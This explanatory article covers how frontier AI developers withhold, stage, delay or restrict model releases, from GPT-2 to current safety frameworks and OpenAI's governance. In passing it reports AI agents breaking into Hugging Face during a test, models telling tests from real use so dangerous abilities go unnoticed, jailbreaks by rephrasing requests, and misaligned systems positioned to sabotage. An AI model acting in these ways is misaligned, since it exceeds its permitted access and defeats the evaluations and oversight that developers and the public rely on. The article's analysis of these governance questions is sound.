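# How frontier AI developers decide to withhold, slow or limit deployment

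## What it means to hold back an AI model

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It decides who can use each model, when they can start, and which of the model's abilities are available to them. Most models go on general sale. Now and then a developer refuses to release a model, releases it late, limits it to approved customers, blocks part of what it can do, or stops training it. The developer may do this because it fears misuse, distrusts the model's own behaviour, lacks the computing power to serve customers, or faces a law in one country that does not apply in another.

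### From training to users

The leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the full set of weights is, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build a model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a particular use.

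Post-training adapts the model for use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers alternate training with tests until they are satisfied, so there is no natural point at which a model is finished, and a company can hold back at several stages.

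The developer then joins the model to other software. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account.

Before release, the developer runs capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, including potentially harmful things such as finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Bengio and colleagues warn that results before deployment do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can escape notice. Safeguards are measures that lower a model's risk: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users, and protecting the weights against theft. Developers usually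 describe the tests and safeguards in a system card, a document published alongside the model.

Users usually reach a model through an app or website, through an application programming interface (API) that connects their own software to it, or by downloading its weights. With an app or API, the model stays on machines the developer controls, so the developer can monitor how people use it, limit their use or cut them off. Nobody can recall weights once strangers have copied them, and users can remove safeguards more easily from a downloaded model.

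### Deployment inside and outside the company

External deployment means making a model available to anyone outside the company, whether the public or a few chosen partners. Internal deployment means using it for real work inside the company that trained it, such as writing the company's own code. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction and note that outsiders know little about the systems developers use internally. A company that refuses to release a model may therefore still be using it internally.

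Restraint takes several forms, and they affect different people.

| Form | What the developer does | Who can use the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Decides not to release a finished model and sets no release date | Employees, or nobody |
| Delay | Releases the model later than planned, or later in one market than in another | Employees, and customers in markets where it is already on sale |
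| Staged release | Releases smaller versions first, or admits users in groups, and studies the effects between steps | A growing circle |
| Restricted access | Offers the model, or some of its abilities, only to approved users | Approved users |
| Removal of an ability | Releases the model after training an ability out of it or blocking it | All customers, without that ability |
| Pause | Temporarily stops training, testing, internal use or release | Depends on which activity stops |

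Only a pause in training keeps a more capable model from coming into existence. The other measures control what happens to abilities the developer has already created. Withholding and delay can look identical when they are announced, and outsiders can tell them apart only if the model is later released. For example, OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 without setting a new release date.

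### The scale from closed to open

A developer can keep everything about a model private, publish everything, or choose something in between. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged these options on a scale of six levels, drawing on systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022.

Nobody outside the developer can access any part of a fully closed system, as was the case with DeepMind's language model Gopher. Gradual or staged release is the next step toward openness. Hosted access lets people use a system through a simple interface while it runs on the developer's servers, as with the image generator Midjourney. API access, which is how OpenAI first offered GPT-3, gives outsiders more scope to study and build on a model. The developer of a downloadable model releases the weights but withholds something else, often the training data. A fully open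 system comes with its data, code, weights and documentation, as with BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research community.

Each step towards openness makes outside audits and research easier and weakens a few rich companies' hold on the technology, but it also makes misuse harder to control. In the middle of the scale, access can be either public or gated, meaning that someone selects the users. Gating can fail if approved users share passwords or screens, or if the model's weights leak. When Stability AI offered hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion ahead of a planned release of the weights, the weights leaked after 12 days.

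Staged release fits the scale badly because it is a process that unfolds over time, whereas a model can remain at any of the other five levels. Solaiman acknowledges that GPT-2 began as a staged release and later counted as downloadable. The scale is most useful for correcting the habit of sorting models into "open" and "closed". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls that a false dichotomy and adds that the benefits and risks depend on exactly which components a developer publishes.

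### Three hard cases

Suppose thousands of a company's employees use a model every day but no customer can. The model is fully closed on Solaiman's scale, but the company has deployed it internally and withheld it externally. It does real work and, if it runs as an agent, acts on the company's own computers. Outsiders cannot use it to write fraudulent emails. But misalignment, meaning behaviour or aims that conflict with what the developer and users intend, can still do damage on the company's network, and someone can still steal the weights.

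A developer that gives a model to fifty partner firms has deployed it externally with restricted access, even if headlines call it unreleased. The access is restricted because the developer chooses who can use the model and can revoke permission. Whether access is restricted does not depend on the number of users, since fifty large firms may have more staff than a modest public product has customers.

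A public model with its most dangerous ability blocked is harder to classify. The developer has deployed the model but held back the ability, and how firmly depends on the method. A model that never learned the relevant material may lack the ability. If the developer has only trained the model to refuse, or put a filter in front of it, the ability may remain in the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes obtain harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A developer may also offer the unblocked version to approved customers, so the same model is public in one form and restricted in another. Solaiman's levels do not cover blocked abilities, because they describe only access to the system and its components.

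### GPT-2, 2019

The best-documented early example of a developer holding back a model is GPT-2, which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The model was tiny by present standards, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training). It had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web, and it could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It was concerned about fake news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing.

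OpenAI published a much smaller version of the model, some code for generating text and a technical paper. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that some researchers could already reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

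OpenAI released the full model nine months later. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence as 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's earlier posts give slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.) It describes this as a staged release that OpenAI chose instead of publishing the full model in February. In its February post, however, OpenAI gave no such schedule and committed only to discussing the strategy again in six months. The withholding became a staged release when OpenAI released the next model in May, and an update from that month uses the term.

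While the public had only the smaller versions of GPT-2, OpenAI gave outside researchers restricted access to the larger ones, including the largest, under a non-commercial legal agreement or through a secure interface. Teams at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied persuasion, extremist use, bias and detection.

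The research gave reasons for caution. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the GPT-2 samples. The Middlebury team showed that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated that a detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy in real use.

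OpenAI released the full model anyway, mainly because readers found its output only slightly more credible than that of the largest version already public. In November, OpenAI reported credibility ratings of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It had also found "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

That finding is weak evidence about the value of staging. OpenAI had watched public forums, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that states and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe. The public also didn't have the full model for most of the period, so it could not have misused it. One would expect no known harm whether the delay had worked or the danger had been small from the start.

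Many researchers believed the danger was small. Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics had reacted mostly negatively, saying that the model was nothing special and that keeping it secret served only to generate publicity. The researcher Anima Anandkumar, in a response collected by Packt Hub, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science.

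Howard was undecided. He estimated that training a copy in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, which would cost about $50,000 to rent, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. OpenAI's decision would therefore delay copies by at least a couple of months. He thought the delay was worthwhile, and compared it to the time security researchers give people to prepare before they publish a software flaw. But the decision would also shut out small organisations and leave defenders with fewer tools, and it would not stop the users he feared most, such as a foreign government with $100,000 to spend on disinformation.

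By August 2019, about six months after OpenAI first withheld the full GPT-2 model, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated it, though none had yet published a full-size version. Connor Leahy of the Technical University of Munich decided not to publish his after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, *OpenGPT-2*, before OpenAI released the original. Cohen told MIT Technology Review, in *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large models are the best tools for detecting the text they produce. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, agreed that staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy, but saw value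 in the precedent.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) raises the concern that outside auditors who depend on a developer for early access may seem at risk of losing it if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access.

### Lateness with other causes

A model can also be released late for reasons that have little to do with what it might do. For *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, studied 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They identified releases that reached the EU or the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

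Of the releases studied, 11% were late or missing in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. The most striking case was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which ranked as the highest-performing model at the time. Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, but European developers got the API on the same day as American developers, so the model was available in Europe throughout the delay.

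GovAI counted 68 delays and non-releases. (Eleven per cent of 375 is about 41 and seven per cent about 26, so this total seems to count the EU and the UK separately.) It attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unready product. Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training on personal data, and models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. The UK's data protection law is broadly similar, and GovAI attributed the EU's higher rate to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused any delays, but the relevant provisions had applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

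These attributions are tentative, as GovAI itself says, and the report did not go through formal peer review. Companies' public explanations also deserve some suspicion, since a company that dislikes a regulation has an interest in blaming it. The choice of baseline matters more for studying restraint, because a model held back worldwide for six months would count as on time if it then reached Europe and America together. GovAI's percentages therefore measure regional delays, not how often developers hold models back because of danger.

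Where a developer withholds a model can roughly indicate whether the reason is regulation or safety. A model too dangerous for general release would be about as dangerous in Paris as in Chicago, so a developer worried about safety would probably withhold it in both places. Meta released its Llama 4 models everywhere except Europe, which suggests that it was responding to law rather than to concern about the models' abilities. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* also links the case to regulation.

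The test is becoming harder to apply. GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. During those months, some models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, went only to selected organisations. US export controls later led Anthropic to withdraw the restricted version of Mythos as well as Fable, a model it had made widely available. According to R&D World, a 2026 US order sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. A developer that takes part may release a model later because officials think it could be dangerous, whether or not the developer agrees.

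## Promises that tie deployment to measured dangers

When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it had no published rule to follow. Most of the largest developers now have a safety framework, a policy that states which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when it finds them. These frameworks centre on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to apply certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The developer writes these commitments before it knows which model will trigger them, so it does not have to decide what to do in the week of a planned launch. Outsiders can then compare what the developer did with what it promised.

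Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, many more companies promised to write similar frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count twelve companies that have published a framework and six that signed the Seoul pledge but have not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, lists what the frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full ability, a timetable for testing, oversight and a procedure for revising the policy.

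The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but two jurisdictions have since given them legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. Some companies keep a separate document for these duties, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

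### One danger from start to finish

Help with biological weapons is a useful example of the whole procedure, because Anthropic describes its thresholds and safeguards for this danger in some detail. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the newest version, took effect on 8 July.

The developer first names the dangers. Most companies name two to four, and Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitment to look for dangers outside these lists.

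The developer then sets a threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the specialist, one of only a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit to design, test, make and spread a new weapon. The higher threshold concerns weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.

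Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for "otherwise". If the baseline moved forward every year, each new model would add only a little to the one before it, and perhaps none would ever cross the threshold.

Next the developer tests the model. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will be conclusive. A developer can ask the model hard laboratory questions. It can also give a planning exercise to two groups of people with basic training, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. Nobody can test the model by making the weapon, so every test is indirect. Testers also have to try as hard as a real attacker would, because a model that does badly under casual questioning may do better for someone determined. Five of the twelve companies say nothing in their frameworks about matching that effort.

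If the model crosses the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, named after the AI Safety Levels in its earlier policies. Separate models called classifiers screen requests and answers and block dangerous material, though approved users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards, and protects the model's weights against theft. For the higher threshold, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider set of uses.

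The safeguards need testing too. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with reward programmes it had run between April and September. The result is useful if it holds up, but Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it had been met.

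Someone must then judge the remaining risk. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. A structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, is called a safety case. The word "significantly" is hard to apply. Risk is usually measured as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, so a company needs a maximum for that figure before it can call a risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that no company states one. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither says how probable such an event must be before it becomes unacceptable.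 No company gives a firm number for how well its safeguards must work either, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it, wait or stop. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. In practice, then, a test result is one input to the company's judgement about its own product, even though the if-then form of the promise suggests that the result alone settles the decision.

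### What would make each company stop

None of Anthropic's thresholds now triggers an unconditional halt. Version 3.4 of its policy has four thresholds, two of them for weapons. The third concerns misaligned systems in positions where sabotage could make a later catastrophe much more likely, and Anthropic expects it to apply first to models used inside AI companies. The fourth concerns models that automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

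Anthropic judges its own risks, with some outside review. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also covers the review of models before internal deployment and includes notes on unreleased models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. OpenAI cannot deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the requirement also covers development, so without adequate safeguards, OpenAI would have to stop work on the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee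 of the board oversees the process.

How much this binds OpenAI depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the framework for taking misalignment during internal use seriously, but objects that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

OpenAI's practice has since gone beyond its written framework. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to combine its safeguards for training and deployment. Most of the framework dated from December 2023, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier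 AI training*, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It also proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes how the company now moves a model through three stages: research in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), use by employees, and release. A model needs a safety review before each move, including the move to internal use. However, the document describes current practice rather than making a promise, so OpenAI can change the review process without breaking any if-then commitment.

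Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It is the only one of the twelve companies to cover all four of cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also sets levels for instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to work around human control. For each level, it recommends how much security against theft is needed and explains why. It already conducted safety-case reviews before external launches, and in September 2025 it extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automated AI research. But much of the framework is worded as optional. Stelling and colleagues note that the company lists deployment measures it "may include" once a model crosses a misuse level, and that it calls its misalignment levels exploratory and does not tie them to any standard of acceptable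 risk. They found no clear, binding promise to halt development.

Meta promises to stop development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are material and unjustifiable, which commits it to very little. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above its thresholds without appropriate safeguards, but it does not promise to halt development. It could therefore keep training a dangerous model and using it internally indefinitely without breaking its promise.

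### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and set required safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outstripped its ability to comply. The promise survived the first revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) still summed up the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels.

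Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective from 24 February, removed the earlier commitment to pause. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over other developers. Commitments in an appendix apply only where the company can be confident that relevant competitors are following the same recommendations. Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap replaced the old requirements, and Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

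Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, since the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research on leading models. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen" but says it is likely enough to prepare for.

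Anthropic's other reason, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains it, was that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. Reaching one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Failing to declare it could have misled outsiders about the risk.

Critics answered that Anthropic had changed the nature of the promise. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that if the company had always meant to act only when others did, it could have written that. The commenter had read the old text as an unconditional policy with clear lines, and called the move to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that it always intended the policy to be a living document. That justifies revising the policy in general, but it does not show that people who relied on the old promise, including employees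 and policymakers, should have expected this revision.

The old policy was less absolute than the commenter remembered. Stelling and colleagues, who assessed version 2.2 from May 2025, quote a passage in which Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. In version 3, Anthropic made that exception the organising principle of the document. This is a large change, but it extends reasoning that Anthropic had already published.

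The argument about honesty has had one test. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which the old incentives would have discouraged it from declaring. This is weak evidence, because the announcement appeared in a filing to sell shares, and the law gives companies separate reasons to be candid with investors. Anthropic may have made its risk assessments more believable by removing some of their consequences, but assessments with fewer consequences also restrain the company less.

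### Clauses about rivals in other frameworks

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked the clause to growing competitive pressure. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

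Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" has a similar effect to OpenAI's clause, but it affects whether a model crosses a threshold at all, rather than what happens afterward. If a rival's model already makes a certain attack possible, Meta's equally capable model does not uniquely enable that attack. Meta's promise to stop then does not apply, so Meta would not have to announce an exception.

Under both clauses, a developer considers how much danger its model adds rather than how dangerous the model is. Suppose a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of some catastrophe by two percentage points, and a second model of equal ability adds only a tenth of a point because attackers already have the first. The second developer can truthfully say that its contribution is small, and so can the third and fourth, even though the original two points of risk remain. Stelling and colleagues warn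 that such provisions tie standards to industry practice rather than to an absolute level of risk, and could let companies weaken their standards together. OpenAI's conditions give some protection against this, mainly because a public acknowledgement would alert everyone else, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

### How firm the texts are

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria to find out what the frameworks commit companies to. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. Scores on each criterion ran from 0%, for no mention,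 to 100%, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". The overall score is the simple average of the four group scores, each of which is a weighted average.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that adopted the best provision already published by any AI company on each criterion would have scored 54%.

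One criterion asks for a policy to put development on hold when a developer cannot achieve the safeguards it needs. Nobody scored above 50%.

| Developer | Overall score | Score for a promise to halt | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 50% | Firmer about training than about deployment |
| OpenAI | 33% | 50% | No provision for withdrawing a model already deployed |
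| Meta | 21% | 50% | Applies only to models that "uniquely enable" a threat |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% or below | Optional wording |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% or below | Covers deployment, not development |
| xAI | 16% | 50% | The company "may" shut a system down |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that the policies set conditions for halting both development and deployment. The results above seem to conflict with this, but METR recorded whether a policy contained such a condition, while Stelling and colleagues graded how clearly it bound the company. A reader who knows only that a framework has a section on halting will therefore overestimate how firmly it binds the company. xAI's score of 50% also looks generous, because xAI states only what it "may" do, and the score shows that even a detailed scoring guide leaves much room for judgement.

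Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, and checked whether a process existed rather than whether it was any good. A company could score well by clearly defining a threshold that was too high to catch anything. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Other rankings place Google DeepMind well above Meta because they count research and published test results. The Anthropic entry is out of date because version 3 of its framework dropped the promise that earned much of its mark for halting.

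### When tests cannot rule a danger out

An if-then commitment is straightforward to apply when tests clearly show whether a model has reached the threshold, but often they don't. A model may do well on some tests and badly on others, detect that it is being tested, or score so highly that the available tests no longer measure its ability. The developer then has to decide what to do without knowing whether the model has reached the threshold.

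Some developers have applied the safeguards for a threshold before confirming that a model had reached it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still under development. It extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, on 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion before acting, it would have spent those 25 days running a model with Critical capabilities under weaker controls.

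The opposite approach assumes a model has not reached the threshold until someone shows that it has. This spares a developer unnecessary precautions, but the developer may underestimate the model. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist's account in Constantin, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Suppose a developer is unsure whether its model has reached the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *L* the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and *B* the burden of the safeguards, including delay. The safeguards are worth applying when *p* × *L* is greater than *B*. If *L* is a thousand times *B*, a probability of just over one in a thousand is enough. For dangers on the scale of a pandemic, this favours treating the threshold as reached even when the developer thinks it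 probably hasn't been.

The argument weakens as *C* grows. Extra monitoring is a manageable burden, which OpenAI estimated at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. An indefinite halt to training could make a company lose its competitive position, and if suspicion alone can trigger a halt, a developer has a reason to avoid tests that might raise suspicion. A practical objection is that testers will be able to rule out less as models improve, until "cannot rule out" describes every new model and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. Anthropic suggests a partial remedy when it says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder safeguards. A developer could then respond to weak evidence with mild precautions and reserve the most burdensome ones for strong evidence.

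Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to measure, because it concerns the future. A developer meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes *or expects* a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. Doubling here means two years' progress in one, which no test of a single model can establish. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, normal progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and doubled progress is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

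*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, describes how Anthropic applied the threshold. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a model and the other the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic resolved the uncertainty in opposite ways, treating the threshold as met for the company but not for the model it was releasing.

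The consequences of the declaration are also milder than at OpenAI. For this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its internal AI development, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and a Risk Report that at least one outside expert reviews. None of these requires it to stop training. Anthropic did postpone the pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, but Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei presented the delay as a proactive step to meet a higher standard of safety.

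## Founding commitments and who can stop a release

A safety framework leaves the final decision to people inside the company, so its effect depends on who those people are and who can replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a promise to put humanity's interests first and built unusual corporate structures around it. Such a promise is only a stated purpose unless someone can enforce it in court, and even a legal duty doesn't give anyone the power to stop a particular release. Directors may be required to consider the public's interest and still learn of a launch after it has happened.

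### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In its Charter of April 2018, it gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Directors normally owe a fiduciary duty to a company and its owners, who can sue if the directors neglect it. Humanity cannot sue, so in practice the nonprofit's own directors and the state attorneys general who supervise charities were the ones who could hold it to its purpose.

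The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

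OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions for its Charter promise to stop competing with another project and assist it have been met. If it distrusts its rivals' values, or thinks it is ahead of them, it never has to act on the promise. The promise concerns which developer should finish first and doesn't address whether anyone should proceed, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model of its own. OpenAI also says in the Charter that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society effectively, which gives it a continuing reason to compete.

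OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cited the clause as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. It also cited a cap on shareholders' returns, which OpenAI had adopted to reduce the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but in June the Charter was still on the company's website with the clause intact.

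OpenAI's official mission statement has changed too. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through the nonprofit's tax filings and shows that by 2024 it had been cut to a single sentence that doesn't mention safety. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the loss of the word "safely" to the restructuring. The change probably matters less than the headlines suggested, because the remaining sentence is nearly identical to the mission in the Charter and the longer versions never gave anyone a veto over a release.

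### The board crisis of 2023

The nonprofit's board did keep control of the for-profit subsidiary that OpenAI created in 2019 to raise money, and it could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

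The board did not cite a dangerous model as its reason, so the episode is a poor guide to how a dispute over a release would go. But it showed that a board with clear legal authority can lose to employees and an investor who could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the change. One commitment requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety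 or security.

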